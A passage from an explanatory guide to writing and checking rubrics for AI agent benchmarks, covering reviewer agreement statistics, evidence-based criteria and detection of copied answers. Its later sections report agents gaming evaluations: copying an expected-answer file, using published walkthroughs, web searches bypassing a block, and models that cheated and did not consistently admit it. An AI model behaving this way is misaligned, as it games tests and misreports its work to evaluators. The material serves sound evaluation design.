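Other benchmark builders accept the risk of anchoring to save time. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, a model drafts each rubric from the task text and an expert's reference answer. The task's author or another expert then develops the draft, at least one more expert reviews it, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday questions, the experts who refine the tasks also write the rubrics. These arrangements can catch unclear or incorrect criteria, but everyone who writes or revises a criterion has seen the task text.

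### When models write and review the criteria

Blinding is easier with language models, because builders can start a new session that contains only the permitted information. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for questions given to financial research agents. GPT-5.6 Sol receives the question, a cutoff date and general guidance from finance experts. It researches each expected value without seeing a reference answer or any agent's response. Claude Opus 5 then reopens every source and recalculates every value in a separate sandbox. If the two can't produce a rubric that passes all the checks, a person must intervene.

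To keep the models blind, the team gave them instructions and blocked websites that host benchmark data, but the models' web searches ran on their providers' servers and bypassed the block. An automatic audit therefore checks every session's records for signs that a model looked up the benchmark or its answers.

Review brought the generated rubrics closer to expert-written ones on 50 questions from BigFinanceBench. First drafts matched 41.9% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value, and reviewed versions matched 60.8%. The average gap between scores under the generated and expert rubrics fell from 28.5 to 19.0 points. The test compared review with no review, so it doesn't show how much using a different model contributed.

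Lee and colleagues also ran a blind comparison in which three finance analysts each saw two unlabelled rubrics for each of 45 questions, one written by experts and the other by FinAutoRubric. Of the 135 choices, 107 favoured FinAutoRubric, 21 favoured the experts and 7 were ties. Hiding the source stopped the analysts from simply trusting the human rubric, but they could still tell the two styles apart because FinAutoRubric divides 100 points in steps of 0.1 and the experts used whole numbers. The analysts also worked for the company that developed FinAutoRubric.

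Their reasons were often more about taste than errors. One objected when FinAutoRubric gave credit for intermediate steps, while another wanted more credit for them. Such a comparison shows which rubric people would rather use, but not which one an agent could satisfy without doing the work.

Li, Jin and colleagues went further and had an agent build whole benchmarks for other research agents. After each of ten rounds, five judges reviewed the latest version in separate sessions. Each had one question to answer:

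- whether the benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure
- whether its materials and grading are correct
- whether a stronger agent could solve it
- whether progress on it would be useful
- whether it is sound overall

No judge could see another's verdict, and each had to cite at least three pieces of evidence. The building agent could continue from a version only if all five judges passed it.

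Another judge checked whether the agent was fitting its revisions to the mistakes of the models that had tried the tasks. For each change, the judge assessed whether an independent author would have made the change without seeing those models' answers. The judge had access to the public part of each version but not the private criteria or solutions.

The reviews caught faults that scores alone would have hidden. In one benchmark, the tasks looked easy because notes in the supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. In another, the fifth version had the lowest score so far and would have been the best candidate for a hard benchmark, but it failed the check on whether anyone could solve it. The agent returned to an earlier version and eventually produced a harder one that passed all five checks.

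Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmarks, attempted the tasks, graded the answers and filled all five reviewing roles, so the judges were not fully independent. Running them in separate sessions prevents one verdict from influencing another, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The agent also read the verdicts before each revision. Over ten rounds, it could learn what satisfied the judges, much as a model in training can learn to exploit the judge that sets its reward.

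### Agreement on 72 criteria

Builders often report how often reviewers agreed as evidence that their review worked. The two reviewers in Hua and Lian's study answered one question about each of the 72 criteria: does the employee's view contain enough evidence? The first said yes to 67 and the second to 69. They agreed on 66, including one that both rejected, so they must have approved 65 together. The other six were splits:

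| | Second reviewer: enough | Second reviewer: not enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: enough** | 65 | 2 | 67 |
| **First reviewer: not enough** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 69 | 3 | 72 |

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, which is (65 + 1) ÷ 72 = 91.7%. But two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the criteria. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to correct for such luck with the same formula:

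> corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

Kappa imagines that each reviewer hands out verdicts at random but keeps the same totals. Both would then approve a criterion with probability 67/72 × 69/72, and both would reject it with probability 5/72 × 3/72:

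> chance agreement = 0.892 + 0.003 = 0.895
>
> kappa = (0.917 − 0.895) ÷ (1 − 0.895) = 0.21

AC1 assumes that reviewers guess only on difficult criteria, and takes lopsided totals as a sign that few criteria are difficult. The two reviewers gave 136 approvals in 144 verdicts, a share of 0.944:

> chance agreement = 2 × 0.944 × (1 − 0.944) = 0.105
>
> AC1 = (0.917 − 0.105) ÷ (1 − 0.105) = 0.91

Agreement on the same 72 pairs of verdicts therefore looks barely better than chance under kappa and excellent under AC1. Kappa's assumption is closer to the truth if the reviewers approved criteria out of habit, while AC1's is closer if nearly all the criteria really had enough evidence. The table can't show which explanation is right.

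Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. If both reviewers had rejected one of the 65 criteria they approved, raw agreement would still be 91.7%, but kappa would rise to 0.36. Hua and Lian give a 95% interval for kappa of −0.05 to 0.42. In their audit of the judge, experts agreed with it on 93.8% of 240 marks, only slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other, but kappa was 0.85 because the marks included many more failures.

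Kappa and AC1 also differ widely for the analysts in FinAutoRubric's blind comparison. Any two analysts made the same choice 67% of the time on average. Because most choices favoured FinAutoRubric, estimated chance agreement is 66% under kappa and 17% under AC1, which gives scores of 0.03 and 0.60 respectively.

Builders can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the full table. In this case, the table shows that the reviewers flagged seven criteria between them but agreed on only one. That one turned out to be the only real gap in the environment, and Hua and Lian repaired it.

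Some measures of agreement are too generous to be useful. Two experts rated the automatically generated tasks and rubrics of *SkillForgeBench* (2026), and 95.9% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. But their average ratings were 4.46 and 4.53, and two raters choosing randomly between 4 and 5 would always be within one point.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a criterion is valid. Two reviewers who approved everything without reading it would have 100% agreement and an AC1 of 1. Careful reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer if they share an assumption or have answered the wrong question.

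In the invoice task, two reviewers might both approve the criterion "Recommends disputing the overcharges" because the folder contains enough evidence to support it. But they would not have checked whether an agent needs that evidence to meet the criterion, and an agent can guess the recommendation without opening the folder.

Hua and Lian's reviewers also checked only whether the evidence was sufficient, and agents sometimes passed criteria without reading enough of it. When agents could see all of an employee's files, they passed in 53 of the 228 cases (23%) where they had not read enough of the listed evidence for a criterion. Hua and Lian point out that some may have found another valid source, so these passes may not all be shortcuts. A reviewer could read the 53 runs to find out which ones are.

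Results from one PharmaCo task suggest that experts can share a blind spot about the work itself. The two experts' file selections overlapped heavily across the eight tasks. Before the runs, Hua and Lian had every selection rechecked for enough evidence, and one expert added a file to each of the two selections that fell short. But in a task about defending a validation, agents did worse with either expert's selection than with the full set of files, by 13.0 points on average. They found the listed evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suspect that both experts left out related records that an agent needs to interpret the evidence. Because this is only one task, the difference could also be due to chance.

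Reviewers that are copies of the same model have even more in common. Li, Jin and colleagues include a task about locked pesticide storage in rural Sri Lanka, where a large trial found no significant reduction in poisonings. The solver has to decide whether the evidence refutes the idea that locked storage prevents poisonings. The task text includes the point that a plausible mechanism doesn't outweigh a large trial with no effect, and the question of why support from the World Health Organization shouldn't override the trial. One criterion gives credit for explaining that such support doesn't override the trial, which is clear criterion leakage because the question already implies it. If this version went through the five-judge review, the judges missed the leak or didn't consider it a fault.

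Reviewers can also agree because none of them checked the facts. The analysts who compared finance rubrics saw three expert rubrics with errors, although experts had reviewed those benchmarks before release. One rubric, for a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, included two kinds of expense in a profit measure that excludes both. Two analysts, who had used an assistant with web access to check figures, noticed the error. The third, who had not done so, judged the rubrics by how they distributed points and preferred the faulty one.

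## Writing criteria that require evidence

The only way to fix a criterion that a single sentence can satisfy is to rewrite it. Even with the new task text, the two-sentence invoice report earns 2 of the remaining 7 points because it recommends a dispute. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* calls a rubric "hackable" if a poor answer can easily get a top score. One of the warning signs it lists is credit for merely asserting something. If a rubric awards points for recommending a café that is "quiet" and has "fast Wi-Fi", an agent can write those words about any café. The guide recommends tying criteria to evidence specific to the task.

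Builders can often do this by replacing a criterion about what the report says with one about what the work produced:

| Evidence | Criterion about the report's wording | Criterion about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | Says that the agent calculated the average delay | Gives the average delay as 4.2 days |
| Intermediate result | Says that the agent removed faulty readings | Lists the three faulty readings by time |
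| Changed record | Says that the agent moved the meeting | The calendar shows the meeting at 3 p.m. and no longer at noon |
| File | Says that the agent made a chart | The saved chart plots all 12 monthly totals correctly |
| Traceable source | Says that the refund follows company policy | Gives the $500 limit and the policy section that sets it |

An agent can write anything in the middle column without starting work. To meet the criteria on the right, it has to find something out or change something, unless it can guess or copy the answer.

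### The invoice rubric, rewritten

Two of the invoice rubric's last three criteria require the report to say that the agent checked prices and looked for duplicates. Builders can drop them, as before, or replace them with criteria about what those checks should find. Suppose the $4,180 overcharge consists of $2,600 on invoice 1147, for a delivery that invoice 1093 had already billed, and $1,580 in prices above the cap, spread over six other invoices. The last three criteria then become:

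| Old criterion | New criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Says that prices were checked against the contract cap | Gives the correct excess for at least five of the six invoices with prices above the cap | 2 |
| Says that duplicates were looked for | Names invoice 1093 as the earlier bill for the delivery on invoice 1147 | 1 |
| Recommends disputing the overcharges | Recommends disputing the overcharges (counts only if the report also earns the points for invoice 1147 or for the excess amounts) | 2 |

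The task text already requires the invoice number and amount of each item, but an agent would have no reason to mention invoice 1093. The builders therefore need to add a sentence such as "For each item, name the document that shows the company does not owe it," which doesn't reveal that there are duplicates.

The price criterion accepts five invoices out of six because an agent that misses one already loses 3 points for the wrong total. The recommendation has a condition because an agent can guess that a dispute is the right advice. A program can apply this condition after the judge has marked each criterion, so the judge decides only one simple thing at a time. This helps because judges often accept compound criteria that a report only partly meets.

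The two reports can now be graded again. Suppose the honest agent works from the new text and still misses the $220 overcharge. Its report lists invoice 1147, points to invoice 1093 and gives the correct excess for the other five invoices.

| Criterion | Points | Two-sentence report | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the total overcharge of $4,180 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Names invoice 1147 as a duplicate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
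| Gives the correct excess amounts | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Names invoice 1093 as the earlier bill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends a dispute, with a finding to support it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **0** | **7** |

The honest report keeps its original score of 0.7, while the report with no work behind it drops from 0.5 to 0.

This approach is harder to use when there is no error to find. If the supplier had billed correctly, a careful agent and an idle one could both report a difference of $0, much as the do-nothing agent passed τ-bench's impossible tasks. The builders could ask for a table that shows the price on each of the 40 invoices next to the cap, since an idle agent couldn't fill it in.

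### The right ratio without the fit

An agent can also reach a correct final value by a method that skips the work. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), by Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example from physics. A lab wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. A Raman spectrum shows how a material scatters laser light, and the ratio between two of graphene's peaks indicates how many defects the sample has. The task, which comes from Terminal-Bench, is to fit the peaks by finding the curve that best matches each one, which gives its position, width and height.

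PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, describes a test with a shortcut script. The script read the height of each peak directly from the data without fitting anything. It still got the expected defect ratio in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The builders added checks on the fitted values for each peak, which the script could not pass.

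A ratio is especially easy to get right by accident because errors can cancel out. If the true heights are 300 and 600 and the script reads 330 and 660, the ratio is 0.5 either way. Errors can also cancel out in a total. An agent that misses the $220 overcharge on one invoice and wrongly adds $220 on another still reports the correct total of $4,180, but its list of amounts is wrong.

The extra checks are fair because the task requires a fit. If the lab needed only the ratio and the script also got it right on real samples, reading the heights would be a simpler method rather than a shortcut. But all eight spectra were synthetic, so the script's success doesn't show that it would work on real ones.

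Checks on files and intermediate values can also fail an agent for reasons unrelated to the skill the task measures. The builders ran several models three times on each task, and gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It left no result file in 11 of those runs and produced a wrong fit in the other two. The score was the same for both kinds of failure, and the builders found the difference by reading the trajectories.

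### Giving the judge the evidence

A criterion about a calendar or a saved chart is useful only if the grader can see them. OpenAI's *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) consists of 169 personal tasks, such as managing finances or finding childcare, in simulated apps and websites. Its main grader, GPT-5.6, receives the request, the relevant chat history, the rubric, the agent's final response, any files the agent created, and a record of how the environment's state changed between the start and the end of the run.

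The grader must mark each rubric item separately and use only the evidence provided. It must verify that any file the agent claims to have made exists, and it may give credit only for actions the agent completed. For example, if an agent says it has moved a dental appointment, the grader can check the record for the new time. This should help with the kind of criterion that Dücker and colleagues found hardest to grade from extracted files, such as whether the agent sent a message.

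A before-and-after record is also good evidence of what an agent did not change. Under the invoice task's instructions, the agent may not change the existing files or contact the supplier, but no rubric criterion covers either limit. With such a record, the builders could add a penalty for breaking each one.

Reading files usually doesn't change the environment, so an agent that opened all 40 invoices and one that opened two could leave it in the same state. To tell them apart, the judge needs the trajectory or a criterion that requires a detail from the files.

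*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) specifies the evidence for each part of its rubric. Its 129 coding tasks are built from real users' sessions with coding agents. A judge scores every task on the same 11 quality dimensions, each from 0 to 2. Seven dimensions depend on the source code. The other four (code execution, data authenticity, interface and interaction, and information presentation) require evidence from running or displaying the finished product. Separate agents collect this evidence before the judge assigns scores, and the whole process runs three times.

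Source code can look complete when the product isn't. Shi and colleagues point out that an application can contain every operation that the tests check but lack the controls a user needs. For example, a judge that reads the code may find a working export function, while one that opens the application finds no export button.

The team first gave the judge model the rubric that human markers had used, but its scores didn't match theirs closely enough. Over several rounds, the team rewrote the judge's instructions to specify what evidence each score requires, without changing the dimensions, weights or human scores. The judge then reached human-level agreement on several dimensions, but not all. Wording that is clear enough for a person may therefore not specify the evidence precisely enough for a judge model.

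Shi and colleagues also had agents revise their products using feedback from the rubric, and scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points. They take this as support for the rubric, but the support is weak because the feedback and the new scores came from the same rubric. Agents would probably score higher on a flawed rubric too if told what it penalised.

### What a cited file proves

ShellBench has 87 source criteria, which require the agent to list the files it used. The list is weak evidence that the agent read those files, because it can copy the names from a directory listing. The agent can also use a file and leave it off the list.

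The results are hard to interpret. In the dinner task, for example, most attempts failed only on source naming. An old listing shows the restaurant Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms that someone has hired the whole place for that evening. The answer has to name the files that settle the budget and the timing. Koc and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their counts which records an agent read or why it left one out. The failures may include agents that read everything and agents that found the right restaurant some other way.

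A file name is stronger evidence when it is harder to guess. The median rubric-graded task in ShellBench has 188 files, so a random guess would almost always fail, but an agent could pick out a file called something like "dinner_budget" from its name alone. Some of the 87 criteria require the agent to identify the record that settles a conflict between two others. These are harder to fake because the agent has to know that the conflict exists.

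Builders can get stronger evidence that an agent read a file by requiring a detail that appears only inside it. For example, a criterion for the dinner task could require the answer to rule out Marlowe Bistro because of the private hire. An agent that knows only the email's file name probably couldn't write that. Builders can also check the trajectory to see whether the agent opened the email, but an agent can open a file and ignore its contents.

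The most direct way to check whether an agent used a file is to change the file and run the agent again. In the invoice task, the builders could copy the folder and lower the price cap in the copied contract. An agent that uses the contract will report larger excess amounts for the second copy. This doubles the number of runs, so it probably makes sense only for a few important criteria.

None of this is necessary if the purpose is to let the user check the answer. The user needs the file name to do that, so a ShellBench source criterion works as written, though meeting it shouldn't count as evidence that the agent read the file.

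### Criteria from attempted solutions

Builders may not know in advance which evidence separates good work from bad. *RubricCraft*, published in October 2026, describes a method that looks for this evidence in agents' attempts. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals in a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric checks that the new column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unchanged.

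Suppose one agent writes a sum formula in each row, and another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when someone corrects a sales figure. A third agent writes formulas and also restyles a heading on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as a change. These gaps in the rubric aren't obvious until someone compares the attempts.

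The method automates this comparison in four steps:

1. Agents attempt the task, ideally with different models and settings.
2. A grader marks every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence from the workbook.
3. An analyser looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, and for criteria that good attempts fail.
4. A fixer adds or rewrites criteria, and the system tests the new rubric.

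A criterion can be useful even if every attempt meets it. For example, the rubric should still check a safety limit that all the agents respected.

RubricCraft tested its rubrics on outputs from three models across 259 spreadsheet tasks. It counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that mattered matched the expected workbook, which gave 312 wrong outputs. The simpler rubrics passed 42.6% of these and the RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5%, a difference of about 41 outputs. The simpler rubrics also failed 2.6% of the outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, while the RubricCraft rubrics failed none.

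The improvement doesn't show that comparing attempts works, because the rubrics in this test were built from the attempts of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rubric writer also had detailed instructions. More importantly, the writer could see how the expected workbook differed from the original, and this access to the answer may explain much of the improvement.

To test the effect of varied attempts separately, the team repaired rubrics using outputs from three model families. This changed 29 of the 259 rubrics, including 20 that had stayed the same when repaired with a single attempt. Reviewer agents examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. They also found that the expected workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases. When outputs from several good models conflict with a rubric, builders should therefore check the reference answer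 as well as the outputs.

But models can also share a mistake. After the repairs, the judge passed 61% of GPT-6 Astra's 19 wrong outputs on these tasks, up from 11%. Some of those outputs were counted as wrong only because the expected workbook contained an error, but at least one repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Reading the models' attempts is a good way to find questions about a rubric, but an expert still has to answer them.

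### Putting the answer in the rubric

A criterion that requires a correct value is only useful if the judge has that value. The rubric-quality guide calls a criterion "ungrounded" if the judge has no answer or procedure to check against. Its example is a task to calculate the totals for 30 invoices, with a rubric that awards 10 points if the "totals are correct" but doesn't list them. The judge has to calculate the totals itself or accept the agent's.

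In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) measured how much the answer contributes to grading reliability. Six fairly cheap model configurations wrote answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams, then graded all the answers. Lin then had them regrade the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the scoring guide removed. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges, so a reliability of 1 would mean the judges are interchangeable.

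| What the judge received with the question and answer | Reliability | Change in average score (share of full marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent. Lin concludes that the judges rely almost entirely on the official answer. Without it, scores stayed as spread out as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but the spread shrank to about a third of its previous size on questions that they could check only against the official answer.

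Most agent tasks are probably of the second kind. In the invoice task, for example, a judge couldn't know the $4,180 total without reading the invoices. The result therefore supports giving the judge expected values, but not dropping criteria that contain the answer, as those in the invoice rubric do. Deleting them would be closer to Lin's third condition than to the second.

The study has other limitations. It used exam questions rather than agent tasks, and the judges graded each answer only once in the reduced conditions. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks that never had an official answer. No human marked the answers, so the study shows that the judges were consistent but not whether they were right. The answers were also genuine and mostly good attempts, so the study can't show whether an official answer would stop a judge from crediting work that an agent only claims to have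 done.

### When a criterion is too strict

Builders can easily make evidence requirements too specific. If the invoice rubric required a spreadsheet with a tab called "price check", an agent that found every overcharge with a script would fail. The rubric-quality guide calls such criteria "rigid".

A hackable criterion needs tightening and a rigid one needs loosening, but the same warning sign can point to either. The guide's team, from the data company Snorkel AI, had five simulated experts vote on whether each criterion was essential, and used a standard formula to turn the votes into a rating:

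> content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

A criterion's ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6 if four of the five vote for it, and −0.6 if only one does. The team then planted defects in expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench. The average ratio fell as they made more criteria hackable, and almost as steeply as they made more criteria rigid. The builders therefore have good reason to reread a criterion with a low ratio, but they can't tell from the ratio which way to change the criterion.

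A simple classifier that combined 17 such measures correctly identified the planted defect in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to identify the defect directly, did so in 56.7%. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound and missed all 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria. However, the classifier's measures compared each damaged rubric with the original, which builders won't be able to do.

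*DAComp* deals with rigidity by including several acceptable solutions in the rubric. Its 100 data-analysis tasks ask open-ended business questions that analysts may reasonably answer with different methods. Each rubric splits the question into requirements and then into smaller ones, about six per task. Experts list the valid approaches to each smaller requirement, called paths, and every path has its own criteria. The average task has about 13 paths, or roughly two per smaller requirement. The judge picks the path that best matches the agent's work and applies only that path's criteria.

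DAComp lets agents choose their method but still checks their results. When a listed solution path leads to a definite number, the DAComp team calculates it with a program, and the judge checks the agent's figure against it. For sound methods that aren't listed, the rubric has looser criteria based on the quality of the method. The team also sampled outputs from five models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every approach they found. Another model, or a person, might still try an approach that isn't listed.

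Allowing multiple paths to the same points can also create a shortcut. If one path requires a calculated figure and another only a sensible explanation, an agent can earn the points with less work by choosing the explanation. Builders should check that every path requires comparable evidence.

The invoice task doesn't need separate paths for finding the duplicate. One agent might match delivery numbers, while another compares the quantities billed with the quantities delivered, but both should arrive at invoices 1093 and 1147. A criterion about those two invoices accepts either method. The builders still need to decide which ways of reporting the result are good enough, and they can write that down for the judge:

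| Part of the criterion | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The report identifies invoice 1093 as the earlier bill for the delivery on invoice 1147 |
| Evidence | The saved report, checked against the two invoices |
| Accept | Any wording that links the two invoices to one delivery, including a table row |
| Reject | "Some invoices appear to repeat earlier ones", or invoice 1147 without the earlier bill |
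| Ignore | How the agent found the match, and whether it gives the delivery number |

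## Checking for copied answers and solution paths

A criterion that requires invoice numbers 1093 and 1147 keeps an agent from earning the point with a vague sentence, but an agent that copied them still gets full credit. The judge has instructions to ignore how the agent found the match. That makes sense for grading, because agents may use different methods, but builders therefore need a separate check for copying.

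An agent can copy from four sources, and each leaves different evidence:

| Source | In the invoice task | Records that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The report repeats the instructions | The task text and the submission |
| Answer file left in the environment | The agent opens a colleague's finished summary | The list of files at the start, and the trajectory |
| Published solution found during the run | The agent finds the benchmark's answers on a website | Search queries, visited pages and network logs |
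| Benchmark material seen in training | The agent states the $4,180 total without opening an invoice | The training data, which outsiders rarely have, or a trajectory with no work before the answer |

Agents that copy the task text can pass criteria just by restating the task, which builders can prevent by rewriting the criteria. Copying from the other three sources can produce a correct answer, which would pass even a good rubric.

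The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "solution contamination" for answers that an agent finds in the environment or on the web. The agent solves the task with information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation the task imitates. Unlike training data contamination, this can affect tasks newer than the model, because the agent can look up their solutions.

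CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. An employee at a real company who found a colleague's finished invoice summary would be sensible to use it, but an agent that does so in the benchmark violates task validity. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) takes the same view that earlier access to an answer is not contamination in itself.

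### Answer files and published solutions

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the data company Scale AI in which an agent had to write two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answer and copied the text word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed.

In another Scale AI task, the agent had to clean disorganised data and present the results in a spreadsheet, a written report and slides. Most of the reward came from matching a set of expected files, so an agent could score well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning any data. The same figures also counted in all three files, so one copied number could earn credit three times.

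Shi, Sharma and colleagues treat a rubric that agents can exploit and an agent that cheats as separate problems. To fix the rubric, they recalculate the results from what the agent submitted, merge repeated criteria and use the expected files only as a secondary check. To show that an agent cheated, they look for evidence in its trajectory, such as opening the answer file. Benchmark builders need both methods, because a complete and correct copied answer could pass the recalculation.

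CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations and found agents using published solutions. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case. Cybench, one of the benchmarks, has 40 "capture-the-flag" puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or examine its files to find a secret string, the flag. GPT-5 solved puzzles using online walkthroughs three times, and o3 did so once. On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks that CAISI ran, o3 twice read a later version of the software that already contained the fix.

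An agent can sometimes find a solution without the internet. CAISI discovered that agents had found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file in its Cybench setup. In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's version history, though never at the actual fix. All these counts are minimums because the reviewing model may have missed cases. The agents were models from 2025 or earlier.

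### Comparing the wording

Builders can combine the practices of several benchmarks into a four-step check:

1. Compare the submission with the reference answer, any answer files and public solutions.
2. Discount wording that also appears in the task text.
3. Find where the answer first appears in the trajectory and what the agent did before that.
4. Give doubtful cases to a person.

A program can do the first two steps for every submission. A common measure is n-gram containment, where an n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. It goes back to *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, a 1997 paper by Broder, Glassman, Manasse and Zweig about finding near-duplicate web pages. Each different sequence counts once:

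> containment = word sequences in the submission that also occur in the source ÷ all word sequences in the submission

Suppose the colleague's summary in the invoice folder says, "The amount the supplier has billed is too high because invoice 1147 repeats invoice 1093." An agent's report says, "The amount the supplier has billed is wrong because invoice 1147 repeats invoice 1093." The agent's 14 words form 12 three-word sequences. The summary contains all of them except the three that include "wrong", so containment is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

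Four of the nine matches, such as "the supplier has", also occur in the task text, which tells the agent to compare "the amount the supplier has billed" with what the company owes. Removing those four from both numbers gives 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. The same calculation for two other reports shows how the measure can go wrong:

| Sentence in the report | How the agent got it | Containment | Without task wording |
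|---|---|---|---|
| "The amount the supplier has billed is wrong because invoice 1147 repeats invoice 1093." | Copied the summary with a small change | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| "The amount the supplier has billed includes one delivery twice, on invoices 1093 and 1147." | Compared the invoices | 0.31 | 0 |
| "Invoice 1093 had already charged for the goods on invoice 1147." | Reworded the summary | 0 | 0 |

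The second agent did the work, and its overlap with the summary comes entirely from the task text. Other standard wording causes similar false alarms. An honest report and the reference answer may both quote the contract's price clause, for example, so builders should also discount wording from the files the agent is supposed to read. To learn how much overlap is normal, they can compare the reference answer with reports by people who never saw it.

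The third agent copied the finding but none of the wording, so the measure misses the copying. Paraphrasing also defeats this kind of check on training data. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which reworded test questions passed filters that look for shared word sequences, and a fairly small model trained on those questions matched GPT-4's performance.

Builders have to choose how long the sequences and the compared passages should be. Short sequences match by accident more often, but with longer ones a single changed word removes more matches, up to *n* for sequences of *n* words. One copied paragraph barely affects the containment of a long report, so it is better to calculate containment for each paragraph.

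Matching errors can be stronger evidence of copying than matching words. Suppose the colleague's summary gives the excess on one invoice as $312, when the correct figure is $321. An agent that reports $312 probably read the summary, even if it wrote every sentence around the number itself. The correct figure would be weaker evidence, because the agent could have calculated it. An unusual order of steps, or an arbitrary choice that the task didn't require, can also suggest copying. GPT-5.2's knowledge of the `edit_only` parameter, which its task had not explicitly requested, was a clue of this kind. But the error has to be rare, because several models can make the same mistake independently, as they did in the RubricCraft spreadsheet tests.

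An answer as short as "$4,180" has too few words to compare, so builders can instead check the pages the agent read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* for agents that answer medical questions with web search. They measured the longest stretch of text that a retrieved page shared with the question, then had a language model decide whether the page gave away the answer. On one human-labelled dataset, the model found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

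On the most exposed dataset, MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. The effect on scores was much smaller, at most about 4%, partly because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. The questions were mostly multiple choice, so these results are not evidence about rubrics.

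### Where the answer first appears

In many cases, graders can tell from the trajectory whether an agent copied an answer when they can't tell from the wording. In the invoice task, if $4,180 first appears in the output of a calculation after the agent has opened all 40 invoices, the agent probably worked it out. If it first appears when the agent opens the colleague's summary, copying is more likely. If it is already in the agent's first message, the agent must have remembered or guessed it. A grader like LifeVal's, which works from the finished files and a record of changes, could miss these differences.

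In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) automated this check for capture-the-flag puzzles. Their tool puts an agent's steps in order, finds where the flag first appears, and looks for a real attack on the target before that point. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. When agents recovered the flag, an attack came first in 62–87% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

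The remaining 13–38% is not a copying rate, because some puzzles leave the flag where an agent can read it, and an agent can also work out a flag in its reasoning without a visible attack. In 127 cases, the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so people judged where it had come from. They decided that the agent had derived it in 115 cases and recalled it from training in 9. Of the other three flags, one was a guess, one had leaked from the run's context, and one remained unclear.

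Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method that looked for keywords in the command that had produced the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the recoveries supported by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or reveal an exposed answer, depending on what the agent did before.

The trajectory may still not show where the final answer came from. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes competition entries with a reasonable series of steps and a final script that prints a hardcoded flag. The judges couldn't tell whether the flag came from those steps or from a published solution. PaperBench reduces this problem by rerunning each submission's code on a fresh machine, so the judge can distinguish results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in.

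Reviewers should rely on what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the pages it visited, rather than on asking it whether it cheated. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often unhelpful too. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cheating cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

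Reviewers can check a run for copied answers only if someone kept its records. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark about finding security flaws in mobile apps, includes an audit of 124 successful runs. Ten had no saved transcript, so its counts of agents that looked up solutions are minimums.

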